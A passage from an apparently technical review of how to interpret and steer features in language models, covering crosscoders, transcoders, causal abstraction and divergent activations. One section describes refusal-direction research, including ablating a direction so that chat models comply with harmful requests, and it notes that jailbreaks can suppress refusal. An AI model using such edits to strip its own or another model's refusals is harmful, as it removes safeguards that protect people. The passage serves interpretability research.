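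Double counting causes the same problem. At equal nominal strength, adding the whole profile in the three-layer example looks three times as effective as adding 1 at layer 1. If we scale the multi-layer edit down until both edits change the output by the same amount, they can differ only in other effects, such as side effects.

Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, compare steering methods in this way. Their own method trains a dictionary at each layer so that its feature strengths predict the feature strengths at the next layer. They compare it with seven other dictionaries, including crosscoders and CLTs, on eight small language models. In every case they steer at all layers, and they measure how far method $m$ at strength $\alpha$ shifts the model's predictions:

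$$D_m(\alpha) = \mathbb{E}_c\Big[ D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{m,0}(\cdot \mid c)\,\big\|\,p_{m,\alpha}(\cdot \mid c)\big)\Big]$$

Here $c$ is a piece of text, $p_{m,\alpha}$ gives the next-token probabilities under steering, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The team adjusts $\alpha$ separately for each method until $D_m$ reaches 0.05 nats per token. A divergence of that size would change the probabilities of two equally likely tokens to about 65% and 35%.

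The comparison starts from $p_{m,0}$, the model with the dictionary inserted but no steering, because the insertion itself changes the model. On GPT-2 Large, inserting the dictionary at every layer raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, by 6.8%, and inserting ordinary transcoders raised it by 11.8%. Without this baseline, some of that damage would count as an effect of steering.

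Kaneko and colleagues fixed the size of the shift and tuned every strength before they looked at the test results. Their method had the largest effect on sentiment or truthfulness in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task, and the ranking was the same at shifts of 0.01 and 0.10. On Gemma 2 2B, it changed the probability that a classifier rated the text positive by an average of 0.213, compared with 0.185 for crosscoders, 0.181 for CLTs and 0.161 for SAEs. Since the overall shift was the same for every method, more of the shift from theirs went into the intended change in sentiment.

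The edits are matched only on average, so two edits could both reach 0.05 while one changes every token slightly and the other changes a few tokens a lot. Kaneko and colleagues also caution that equal shifts in the output don't imply equal changes to the residual stream or equally specific effects.

They compare dictionaries that each have their own features, so the comparison doesn't show whether different edits of one feature give the same result. But the same procedure would work for the three methods in the sprint. One could tune the scale of each edit of feature 5653 on some prompts until it shifts the output by 0.05 nats, then check on other prompts whether the edits change the same tokens. The scales would have to be reported too, because the matched shifts alone wouldn't show that one edit needed a scale of 2 and another a scale of 32.

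## Does a learned multi-layer feature correspond to something the network uses?

An experimenter can state exactly which vectors to add at which layers and still change something the network doesn't use in its computation. A feature can help a crosscoder or a CLT reproduce the network's activations without being a variable the network uses. Researchers can also start from a hypothesis about what the network computes and search for the matching variable, but a flexible enough search will find a match for almost any hypothesis.

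### Which layers a crosscoder feature depends on

Lindsey and colleagues judged how widely crosscoder features spread by the lengths of their decoder vectors. Demou and colleagues add a measure for the encoder. For each layer $\ell$, they set that layer's activations to zero before they enter the encoder, leave the other layers alone, and record the relative change in the feature's strength:

$$S_i^\ell = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\,\left|\frac{z_i(x) - z_i(M_\ell(x))}{z_i(x) + \epsilon}\right|\,\right], \qquad c_i^{\text{f}} = \frac{\sum_\ell S_i^\ell}{\max_\ell S_i^\ell}$$

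Here $M_\ell(x)$ is the set of activations with layer $\ell$ zeroed, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The ratio $c_i^{\text{f}}$ is the feature's functional coherence. It is 1 if the feature's strength depends on a single layer, and 8 if it depends equally on eight layers. If zeroing one layer changes the strength by 90% and zeroing each of the other seven changes it by 10%, the ratio is 1.6/0.9, or about 1.8. Norm coherence is the same ratio calculated from the lengths of the decoder vectors.

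On eight middle layers of Pythia 410M, a small open language model, standard crosscoder features averaged above 7 in norm coherence but about 2 in functional coherence. The decoder writes to nearly all eight layers, while the encoder effectively reads from one or two.

What it means to set a multi-layer feature to 5 depends on which layers its encoder reads from. If the encoder reads mostly from layer 9, the feature's strength is close to a single-layer quantity. The decoder vectors for the other layers then describe the activations that tend to accompany a particular pattern at layer 9. These are correlations, and layer 9 can't have caused the activations in the layers before it.

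However, low functional coherence doesn't show that the network itself represents the feature in only one or two layers. Neighbouring layers hold much of the same information, so an encoder can detect the feature from any one of them. The zeroing is also applied to the crosscoder's input and doesn't change the network's own run, so the measure describes the dictionary rather than the network.

### Making features read more layers

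Demou and colleagues trace the problem to two properties of standard crosscoders. Each layer has its own encoder and decoder matrices, with no parameters shared between layers, and the training loss doesn't discourage a feature from relying on a single layer. Their alternative, the fmxcoder, builds the matrices for all layers from shared components. During training, it also sets each layer's input to zero with 5% probability but must still reconstruct every layer. A feature that reads only one layer then fails whenever that layer is missing.

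Together, the two changes roughly double the average functional coherence, to about 4 out of a possible 8. Sharing components alone does not have this effect. Coherence varies widely between features. On Gemma 2 2B, a feature for US states and cities reached 6.9, while a digit detector stayed at 1.0. A language model judged that 3 to 13 times as many features represented meaningful concepts as in a standard crosscoder. But features for surface patterns, such as punctuation, still outnumbered the conceptual ones on all four models in the study.

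Some of this improvement follows from the training method, since zeroing layers penalises the dependence that functional coherence measures. Reading more layers doesn't explain the fmxcoder's other main success, which is classifying texts with single features. Fmxcoders trained without the zeroing had average F1 scores (a measure of accuracy) of 74 to 82 on the four models, compared with 47 to 68 for standard crosscoders. Adding the zeroing lowered the fmxcoders' scores by 5 to 9 points. None of these measures involves changing the network's activations, so they can't show which features the network uses.

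### A dictionary that skips a step

CLTs can get the causal structure wrong even when they reproduce every activation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this with a tiny network whose weights the researchers set by hand. It takes four inputs, each +1 or −1, and computes ($a$ XOR $b$) AND ($c$ XOR $d$), where XOR is true if the two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons:

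$$\begin{aligned}
e &= \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), & f &= \text{ReLU}(b-a-1)\\
g &= \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), & h &= \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)
\end{aligned}$$

If $a$ and $b$ differ, one of $e$ and $f$ is 1 and the other is 0. If they are the same, both are 0. The neurons $g$ and $h$ do the same for $c$ and $d$. The second layer has one neuron,

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

which is 1 if both pairs differ and 0 otherwise.

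The researchers trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly using only eight features, all of which read at the first layer. Four of them each detect one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and write both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four detect a pair that doesn't differ and cancel the matching intermediate values. The CLT therefore computes $i$ directly from the inputs, whereas the network first computes $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$ and then uses them to compute $i$.

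The two agree on every input but not under every intervention. Take $a = 1$, $b = -1$, $c = 1$ and $d = -1$, so that $e$, $g$ and $i$ are all 1. If someone removes $e$ before the second layer reads it, $i$ falls to 0. In the CLT, $i$ depends directly on the inputs, so it should stay at 1.

Editing one of the CLT's features could easily hide this error. Suppose neither pair differs, and an experimenter switches on a feature whose decoder vectors add 1 to each of $e$, $g$ and $i$. If the second layer runs freely, it computes 1 from $e$ and $g$, the edit adds another 1, and the answer is 2. Constrained patching over both layers clamps the second layer's output, so the answer is 1. This seems to confirm that the feature produces the answer directly, although the network would have produced it through $e$ and $g$.

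The sparsity penalty encourages such shortcuts because it depends on the length of the single vector formed by concatenating a feature's decoder vectors. Concatenating nine vectors of length 1 gives a vector of length $\sqrt{9} = 3$, while nine separate features with one such vector each have a combined length of 9. The tanh in the penalty levels off, so adding vectors to a feature that is already strongly active increases the penalty even less. A lookup table may need many more features than a step-by-step computation, but only active features add to the penalty, and usually few are active on a given input.

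One possible fix is to add up the lengths layer by layer, as the crosscoder's penalty does. Someone who tried this on CLTs for the language model Qwen 3 reported little difference in how the active features were distributed over the layers. Another possible fix is to let each feature write only to the next few layers, which would rule out long shortcuts but not short ones.

### Do CLTs skip steps in language models?

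In a CLT for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Per-layer transcoders, which each predict the output of only one MLP, showed no such imbalance. On Gemma 2 2B, features in the first two layers supplied nearly all of the CLT's contributions to the most likely next token, whereas the contributions from per-layer transcoders built up steadily with depth.

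The researchers also looked at how Gemma completes a phrase from the MIT software licence with the word "sell". The per-layer transcoders contained features for lists of present-tense verbs, which were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing these features made the model write "selling" instead. They found no matching features in the CLT, whose diagram suggested that the model had simply memorised the licence.

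This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the toy model, because nobody knows the true circuit in Gemma. The researchers accept that the CLT could be right about the licence and the per-layer transcoders wrong. The two Gemma dictionaries also came from different teams, so they may differ for reasons unrelated to skipping steps. One critic suggested that this CLT might just have missed a feature.

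Another critic argued that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, which the toy model doesn't test. The researchers answered that two circuits could agree on all inputs and still work differently. A more direct answer for anyone who edits networks is that the CLT already makes a wrong prediction when someone removes $e$.

To check whether several layers build a feature in parallel, one can stop the later layer from reading what the earlier one added. The later layer still makes its contribution if the layers work in parallel, but not if it was using an intermediate result from the earlier layer. The contribution would also disappear if the later layer only amplified the feature, so one has to compare the directions of what the two layers add. These are roughly the same if the later layer amplifies the feature, and usually different if it uses an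 intermediate result.

### Memorising an input

A dictionary can misrepresent a computation even within one layer. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, trains a transcoder on a layer that replaces each number by its absolute value:

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

On random data, the transcoder learned these two pieces for each coordinate. Olah then made the input $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$ appear 5% of the time. The transcoder learned a feature that activates on $p$ and outputs $p$, though the layer has no such feature. This makes the description sparser, since $p$ now needs one active feature instead of three. Such features became more likely with more repetition and more pressure towards sparsity.

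For example, the feature could have strength $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$. On $p$ its strength is 1 and its output is correct. If we lower $x_1$ to 0.5, the layer's first three outputs become 0.5, 1 and 1. But the feature's strength falls to 0.5, so the feature alone outputs 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. So changing one input coordinate in the transcoder also changes the outputs at the other two.

Olah largely fixed this by also penalising differences between the derivatives of the layer and those of the transcoder, so that both had to respond similarly to small changes in the input. The note is preliminary, and it mentions a loophole in which the transcoder matches the derivatives using features that have large weights but are barely active. In a real network, Olah also wouldn't want a perfect match, because superposition adds small derivatives unrelated to the features of interest.

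### Features that share neurons

A neuron adds up the contributions of all active features before it applies ReLU. If feature A contributes 2 and feature B contributes −3, the neuron's output is 0, and raising A's contribution to 2.5 changes nothing. Without B, the same edit would raise the output by 0.5. So the effect of editing a feature depends on which other features are active.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) measures how common this is in a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. For a given token and neuron, the feature with the largest contribution accounted on average for only 30% of the total size of all contributions. Keeping only that feature at each neuron in the second layer retained 10% of the performance that the full crosscoder recovers there.

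They then trained crosscoders with a penalty on all non-dominant contributions. With a moderate penalty, the dominant features alone retained 63%. The dominant feature's share could double to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction error. Even with a heavier penalty, the features remained about as easy to interpret, judging by how well a language model's descriptions of them matched the tokens where they were active.

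Two crosscoders can have similar reconstruction and interpretability scores even though their features act on the network's neurons quite differently. An experimenter who edited "the same" feature in both would be making different interventions, and would have little reason to prefer one based on these scores. However, a heavy penalty halved the full crosscoder's performance in the second layer. The measure also covers only MLP layers.

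### Fitting any algorithm to any network

Researchers who already have a hypothesis about which algorithm the network uses can test it with distributed alignment search, which doesn't need a dictionary. They train the reversible map used in distributed interchange interventions until the swaps have the effects that the algorithm predicts. The map is usually a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this.

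Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be anything, every algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with every network that meets five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation that produces it.
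4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

Roughly, this works because the map can carry out the whole algorithm itself. By the second assumption, the activations identify the input, so a complicated enough map can compute what the algorithm would do with it. By the third, some activation makes the later layers give that answer, and the map can select that activation.

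The proof shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to train one. One task was to complete sentences in which, say, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the correct next word is "Juana". The algorithm they proposed has one intermediate variable, which records the order in which the names appear. With flexible non-linear maps, it reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% on Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task at all. On a smaller task, certain variables seemed easy to find in the early layers and hard to find in the third when the maps were linear, but this difference disappeared with non-linear maps.

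In practice, the maps had low accuracy when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences. Another proposed algorithm stayed at around 50% accuracy even with a non-linear map, apparently because the map wasn't flexible enough.

### Does it help to allow only linear maps?

A linear map can't solve most tasks by itself, so restricting the search to linear maps should make the claim that a network implements an algorithm less trivial. The name task supports this, since the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the largest model's performance as it learned the task. The restriction also seems to fit language models. Geiger and colleagues noted in 2025 that nobody had found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a large pretrained language model, although small recurrent networks have clearly non-linear representations.

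An analysis that assumes linear representations can't establish that the network uses them. Sutter and colleagues found linear maps that scored higher than the model, which suggests that even linear maps can partly learn the task. The researchers lean towards linearity but say they can't justify this intuition formally.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives a stronger reason for doubt. It considers the absurd hypothesis that the gender of a sentence's subject determines whether the verb is singular or plural, so that "the man" takes "is" and "the woman" takes "are". A language model has a direction that separates male from female subjects and another that influences the number of the verb. The model doesn't use the first direction to set the second, but a linear map can connect them.

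Suppose the gender coordinate $u$ is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman". The verb coordinate $v$ is −1 for both, and the model writes a plural verb when $v$ is above 1. Let the map produce the coordinates

$$y_1 = u, \qquad y_2 = v - 2u$$

On the "man" sentence, $y_1 = -1$ and $y_2 = 1$. If we copy $y_1 = 1$ from the "woman" sentence and hold $y_2$ at 1, then $v = y_2 + 2y_1 = 3$ and the verb becomes plural. Copying in the other direction gives $v = -5$, which keeps the verb singular. Both results match the absurd hypothesis. The outcome depends on what the experimenter holds fixed, as it did with the two particles. If the map had used $v$ as its second coordinate, the swap would not have changed the verb.

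A rotation can do less of this because its coordinates must stay at right angles. In this example, it could raise $v$ from −1 to at most 0, half the difference in $u$, which isn't enough. *Parasite Features* proves that suitable linear maps exist whenever a model has both directions and the two groups of inputs are far enough apart compared with the spread within each group. A similar result holds for rotations under stricter conditions.

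The team found such maps in practice by combining a rotation with a linear map on just two coordinates. One made gender control verb number in Pythia 1B. With another, they seemed to find the "carry the one" variable in Llama 3.1 8B, which the MIB benchmark had proposed as a plausible part of how models add. On "27 + 64", swapping in the value from a sum without a carry changed the answer from 91 to 81. But removing the two coordinates reduced addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Self-repair could hide some of the damage, as the paper acknowledges, and the model might still represent the carry in some other way.

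Another warning sign appeared when the researchers moved activations around the two-dimensional space and mapped the outputs. The direction that separated the prompts was at right angles to the one that changed the answer. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, the two directions could be aligned, with plural subjects already in the region where the model writes plural verbs.

### Many explanations of one network

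Even a map that links the right directions may not be the only one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, then searched for every explanation that passes the usual tests. They found 85 parts of the network that could each do the task alone, and each part had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations as logic gates. When they started instead from two candidate algorithms, they found 159 ways to match an algorithm to neurons with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, and both algorithms had such matches.

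Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of matches between neurons and algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Training one network on several tasks reduced the number of explanations but didn't generally leave just one. These networks are tiny and compute simple functions, and exhaustive searches aren't possible in a language model, so we can't apply the counts to language models.

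Méloux and colleagues discuss whether it matters that an explanation is unique. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network can use any explanation that works. But 159 successful matches give many different ways to set "the" intermediate variable, and success with one doesn't show that the network relies on it rather than another. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that, in causal abstraction, exact agreement under interventions doesn't determine where the network represents each high-level variable. Constructive abstraction requires a location for each variable, but here the learned map determines that location.

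Requiring the map to be linear therefore makes its success somewhat more informative. A successful linear map shows that the network has a direction that distinguishes the relevant inputs and one that changes the output in the relevant way, but not that the network connects them. When a feature spans several layers, the two directions may be in different layers. For example, the feature's vector at layer 6 might track the subject's gender while its vector at layer 12 controls the verb. Editing both layers would change the verb and seem to confirm the feature. To test whether the network connects the two layers, an experimenter could change "man" to "woman" in the prompt, without editing the activations, and check whether the coordinate at layer 12 changes. If it doesn't, only the edit links the two layers.

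## What does successful steering show about a feature?

Much of the evidence that language models have features comes from steering. Researchers add a vector, see the behaviour change, and conclude that the network has a feature for that behaviour. Refusal is a good case for checking this inference because several groups have steered it in different ways. Their results could support any of three claims, each of which needs different evidence.

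| Claim | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Adding this vector at this layer changes how often the model refuses | Steered runs differ from unsteered runs |
| The refusal feature causes refusal | The effect is the same however someone sets the feature, and it carries over to new kinds of prompts |
| The model ordinarily refuses by means of this feature | Harmful prompts raise the feature in ordinary runs, and the refusals stop if someone blocks that rise |

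In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort interpretability claims using Judea Pearl's ladder of causation. Its rungs are association (which activations go along with refusals), intervention (what happens on average when someone changes the activations) and counterfactuals (whether the model would have refused a particular prompt had its activations been different). Evidence from one rung doesn't support a claim on a higher one. If you can predict refusals from the activations at layer 12, those activations contain information about refusal, but layer 12 may not compute the refusal. If editing layer 12 changes the refusal rate, you know the edit has that effect under the conditions you tested, but not whether you have found *the* refusal mechanism or whether the edit will work against new jailbreaks (prompts that get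 round a model's refusals).

Joshi and colleagues call a vector that works in this way a control handle. Saying that the model represents refusal with that vector is a stronger claim, because it means the vector corresponds to a variable in the model's own computation. They suggest looking for effects that transfer to new data, stay specific to the concept, and combine properly with other interventions. For a multi-layer feature, I would add that the effect shouldn't depend on how the edit is divided among the layers.

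About half of 186 annotated claims from 50 interpretability papers could be read as stronger than the method supports. This is a rough count, because the annotators judged a claim's strength by verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers use loosely.

Joshi and colleagues put necessity on the top rung of the causal ladder, because it concerns what a given prompt would have produced without certain activations. Necessity is easier to test in a network than in a patient, since you can rerun the same prompt with those activations removed. But it is hard to decide what else to hold fixed, because later layers may compensate for the missing activations.

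Steering vectors often fail to transfer to new tasks. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, made vectors for 36 writing traits in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They tuned each vector on short questions and then applied it to writing summaries and emails. Many traits became much weaker, and a few, such as writing in the style of a tweet, became stronger. The two settings used different scoring methods, which may explain some of the change. Combining up to four vectors also weakened the traits with each of the several methods they tried.

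### Two interventions on "the refusal direction"

The best-known result on refusal comes from Arditi and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They subtracted a model's average activation on harmless instructions from its average on harmful ones, which gives a vector $r$. Write $\hat r$ for the same vector scaled to length 1. To make the model refuse harmless requests, they added $r$ at the one layer $\ell$ it came from, at every token position:

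$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + r$$

To stop the model refusing harmful requests, they removed the direction at every layer $k$ and every position:

$$h_k \leftarrow h_k - (\hat r^\top h_k)\,\hat r$$

Chat models that normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions complied with many of them after Arditi and colleagues removed a single direction from the models' activations. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless instructions. Arditi and colleagues concluded that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal.

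Removing a direction does more than reverse the effect of adding it. Suppose the projection onto $\hat r$ at layer $\ell$ averages 1 on harmless prompts and 6 on harmful ones. Adding $r$ raises a typical harmless prompt from 1 to 6 without constraining the later layers. Removing the direction sets the projection to 0 at this layer and every later one, and 0 is lower than the value on a typical harmless prompt. The claim that the direction is "sufficient" therefore rests on a change at one layer, while the claim that it is "necessary" rests on holding the projection at 0 across layers.

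A model could pass both tests even if layer $\ell$ had no special role. Suppose layers 10 and 20 can each write the direction independently. Adding it at layer 10 would cause refusals, and removing it everywhere would prevent them. But removing it only at layer 10 might have no effect, because layer 20 would write it again.

*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) computes a separate refusal direction for each layer, so "the refusal direction" can also mean a set of different vectors, one per layer.

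Of these edits, removing the direction at all layers comes closest to showing that the model normally uses it to refuse. Setting the projection at each layer to its value on a similar harmless prompt, instead of to zero, would be more convincing. If the refusals still stopped, we would know that refusal depends on the rise in the projection that harmful prompts cause, and not merely that the model malfunctions when the direction is missing.

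Successful steering with one direction doesn't show that it is the only direction that controls the behavior. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, such as refusing for safety reasons and refusing because the model lacks an ability. The directions differed, but steering with any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing more harmful requests and refusing more harmless ones. Ablation experiments also left other refusal components in place. According to the review of earlier work in *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of directions that can control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal. A jailbreak could suppress the refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful.

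So "set refusal to 5" is ambiguous even at a single layer, but the ambiguity may not matter much if you only want to know whether the model refuses.

### Different vectors, same circuit

In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) studied how a steering vector produces refusal. They computed one vector from the difference in average activations, trained a second to make the desired responses more likely, and a third to favour responses with the desired behaviour over those without it. They compared all three on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, using the same layer for all three within each model, and also used the first kind on Qwen 3 8B.

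For each steering vector, researchers ran the model on the same text with and without steering. They estimated how much each connection between the model's components contributed to the difference, and built a circuit from the most important connections. To test a circuit, they steered the model while holding every connection outside the circuit at its unsteered value. About 10% of the connections were enough to recover 85% of the steering effect.

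The three vectors pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.10 and 0.42, but their circuits overlapped by about 90% or more of the smaller circuit. A circuit found with one vector also recovered most of the effect of another, while random circuits of twice the size recovered less than 10%.

Cheng and colleagues then blocked different routes through the models and measured how often steering still made them answer harmful requests or refuse harmless ones. An attention head's scores determine which token positions it reads from, and its values determine what it copies from them.

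| What they blocked | Average loss of steering effect (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| All changes to attention scores | 8.83 |
| All changes to attention values | 64.00 |
| The vector's direct effect on attention values | 47.00 |
| The vector's direct effect on MLPs | 45.17 |

Constrained patching also freezes attention scores and, for refusal at least, freezing them leaves out little of the effect.

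A vector's meaning can depend on what later components do with it. When the team translated one of the trained vectors for Gemma directly into vocabulary, they got fragments such as "disambiguazione" and "httphttps". After passing it through the value calculations of individual attention heads, they got words such as "prohibition", "forbidding" and "never". They could also set 85–96% of a vector's entries to zero and keep most of its effect.

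These results make it more plausible that refusal is a useful variable at that layer, since quite different ways of changing it lead to refusals through largely the same circuits. However, the researchers found these circuits by comparing steered and unsteered runs on the same text, so a circuit might carry the effect of steering without producing ordinary refusals. One could check this by switching from a harmless prompt to a harmful one, without steering, and letting only the circuit's connections respond to the change. The study also tested only one layer per model, so steering at another layer might involve different circuits.

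### Does the best layer show where the feature is?

The layer where steering works best can vary from one prompt to the next, so finding it for one prompt doesn't establish where the feature is located. *Where to Steer* shows how this can happen in a toy model whose activations are pairs of numbers. Between layers 1 and 2, the model replaces negative numbers with zero. The steering vector is the usual difference between average activations, which is (1, −6) at layer 1 and (1, 4) at layer 2. The table gives a score for the behaviour on four inputs.

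| Input | Unsteered | Steered at layer 1 | Steered at layer 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $t_1$ | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| $t_2$ | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| $t_3$ | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| $t_4$ | −1 | −2 | 4 |

On $t_1$ and $t_3$, the second number is already negative at layer 1, so subtracting 6 from it makes no difference once negative numbers are set to zero. On $t_2$ and $t_4$ it is positive, so the subtraction does make a difference. So each vector helps on two inputs and hurts on the other two, although both are supposed to represent the same behaviour.

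*Where to Steer* then tested 13 behaviours in Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. It measured how steeply the preference for the intended answer rose with steering strength. Choosing the best layer for each prompt, rather than using one fixed layer, raised the average slope by 55% in Llama and 86% in Qwen. The best layer was on average 3.8 layers away from the fixed one in Llama and 6.5 in Qwen.

Those gains depend on hindsight, since the researchers tried every layer on each prompt and kept the best one. When they trained a small network to predict the best layer in advance, the slope rose by only about 19% in Llama and 12% in Qwen.

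Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026), in *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, suggest a simpler explanation for part of the variation. Using yes/no questions about personality traits in two 32-layer models, they trained a system to choose three layers for each question. A much cruder method used one fixed set of layers when it predicted that the trait called for "yes" and another when it predicted "no". When both systems could also decide how many of their layers to use, the cruder one did at least as well in 19 of 24 comparisons. So some of the variation that seems to depend on the prompt may depend only on the answer. The answer probably doesn't explain all of it, because a question's own best layers worked better than those of another question with the same answer.

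They also tested all 4,960 possible sets of three layers and found many that worked almost equally well. The most effective layers were in the middle of the model, where the steering vectors were similar (average cosine 0.65 in Llama 3 8B and 0.61 in Aya Expanse 8B), so one layer could substitute for another. The best sets for individual questions included an early layer with practically no effect a third of the time in Llama and 61% of the time in Aya. Being in the best set is therefore poor evidence that a layer contains the feature.

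Steering the best individual layers together does not always help. For one trait in Llama, the unsteered model chose the matching answer with an average probability of 81.7%. Steering the layer with the largest average effect raised this to 89.2%, but steering the top three layers together lowered it to 73.6%. Each layer received a full-strength vector, so double counting may have contributed to the drop.

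This makes it hard to compare single layers with ranges. In *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) steered three models that produce both text and images. They tried three single layers, three ranges of neighbouring layers, and all layers at once. At each steered layer they added a unit vector multiplied by the steering strength, and they used the same strengths for every setup. Ranges steered more strongly than single layers, but a range of four layers also received four added vectors where a single layer received one.

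The difference between steering at one layer and steering at all layers can disappear when researchers tune each separately. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) used steering to write training examples for a detector of unfaithful text. Steering at one layer gave a better detector than prompting in 12 of 24 setups, and steering at all layers did so in 12 of 28. The best detectors scored 0.692 and 0.697, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best strength was 9.0 for one layer and 0.7 for all layers.

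Whether steering works better at one layer or two can depend on the task. In *Where to Steer*, the same kind of vector did worse at two layers than at one on multiple-choice questions, but better at two when the aim was truthful free-text answers. In Llama, going from one layer to two lowered the slope from 2.36 to 1.19 on the multiple-choice questions and raised it from 3.18 to 4.76 on the free-text answers. The best number of layers probably depends mainly on the steering method and the test, so it would be strange to conclude from these results that truthfulness is a multi-layer feature and the other behaviours aren't.

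### Activations that no input produces

Steering can also change behaviour by putting the network into a state that no real input would cause. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) calls such states divergent. They are easy to create. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. In the paper's experiments on real networks, adding average differences, replacing activations with SAE reconstructions, and swapping learned subspaces all moved activations away from their natural distribution.

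This can be harmless. If a change $v$ to the activation $h$ satisfies $Wv = 0$, where $W$ is the next matrix that reads the activation, then $W(h + v) = Wh$ and nothing after that matrix changes. The edit is also harmless if later layers respond only to a coordinate's sign and it changes the coordinate's size but not its sign. Grant and colleagues stress that whether an edit is harmless depends on the claim being made. An edit that has no effect on the output may still alter an intermediate step, which matters if the claim is about that step.

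The harmful cases involve what they call hidden pathways, which are parts of the network that stay inactive on natural inputs of the relevant kind but become active after the edit. Their example is a small network that reads an activation $(x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4)$ with three units:

$$\begin{aligned}
u_1 &= \text{ReLU}(0.75x_1 + 0.25x_2 + 0.5x_4 - 0.5)\\
u_2 &= \text{ReLU}(x_2 - 0.5)\\
u_3 &= \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - x_3 - x_4)
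\end{aligned}$$

The network outputs "class A" if the sum of its units is above zero. Each class has two natural activations. The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and steering adds this vector to the activations for class B.

| Activation | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
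| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, steered: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, steered: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Steering works on both class B activations, but on (0, 0, 1, 0) it works only through $u_3$, which is never active on a natural input. Someone who looked only at the output would wrongly think they had found how the network recognises class A.

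The hidden pathway can also cause what Grant and colleagues call dormant changes, which are effects that appear only in some contexts. They extend the network with a third class, C, and a context value $c$ that comes from elsewhere. The network answers C if that class's score, $u_3 + c - 1$, exceeds the other scores. After steering (0, 0, 1, 0), the highest other score is 0.25 and $u_3$ is 0.5, so the answer changes to C once $c$ is above 0.75. Without steering, $c$ would have to be above 1.25. An experimenter who tested only contexts with $c$ below 0.75 would miss this effect of steering.

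They suggest checking which ReLU units an edit switches on, testing it in many contexts, and moving edited activations back towards natural ones. To do the last of these, they add a penalty when training the map for a distributed interchange intervention. Suppose an edit should produce an activation in which one variable has the value $u$ and another has the value $w$. They average natural activations with those two values to get a target $h_{\text{CL}}$, and penalise the edited activation $\hat h$ for differing from it:

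$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat h - h_{\text{CL}} \rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat h, h_{\text{CL}})$$

In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought the edited activations closer to natural ones without making the swaps less accurate. On artificial data, the measured distance between the distributions of edited and natural activations was 0.032 after training only for correct behaviour and 0.007 after training only with a version of this penalty. Accuracy was above 99% in both cases. Maps with less divergence also tended to work better on classes they had not been trained on.

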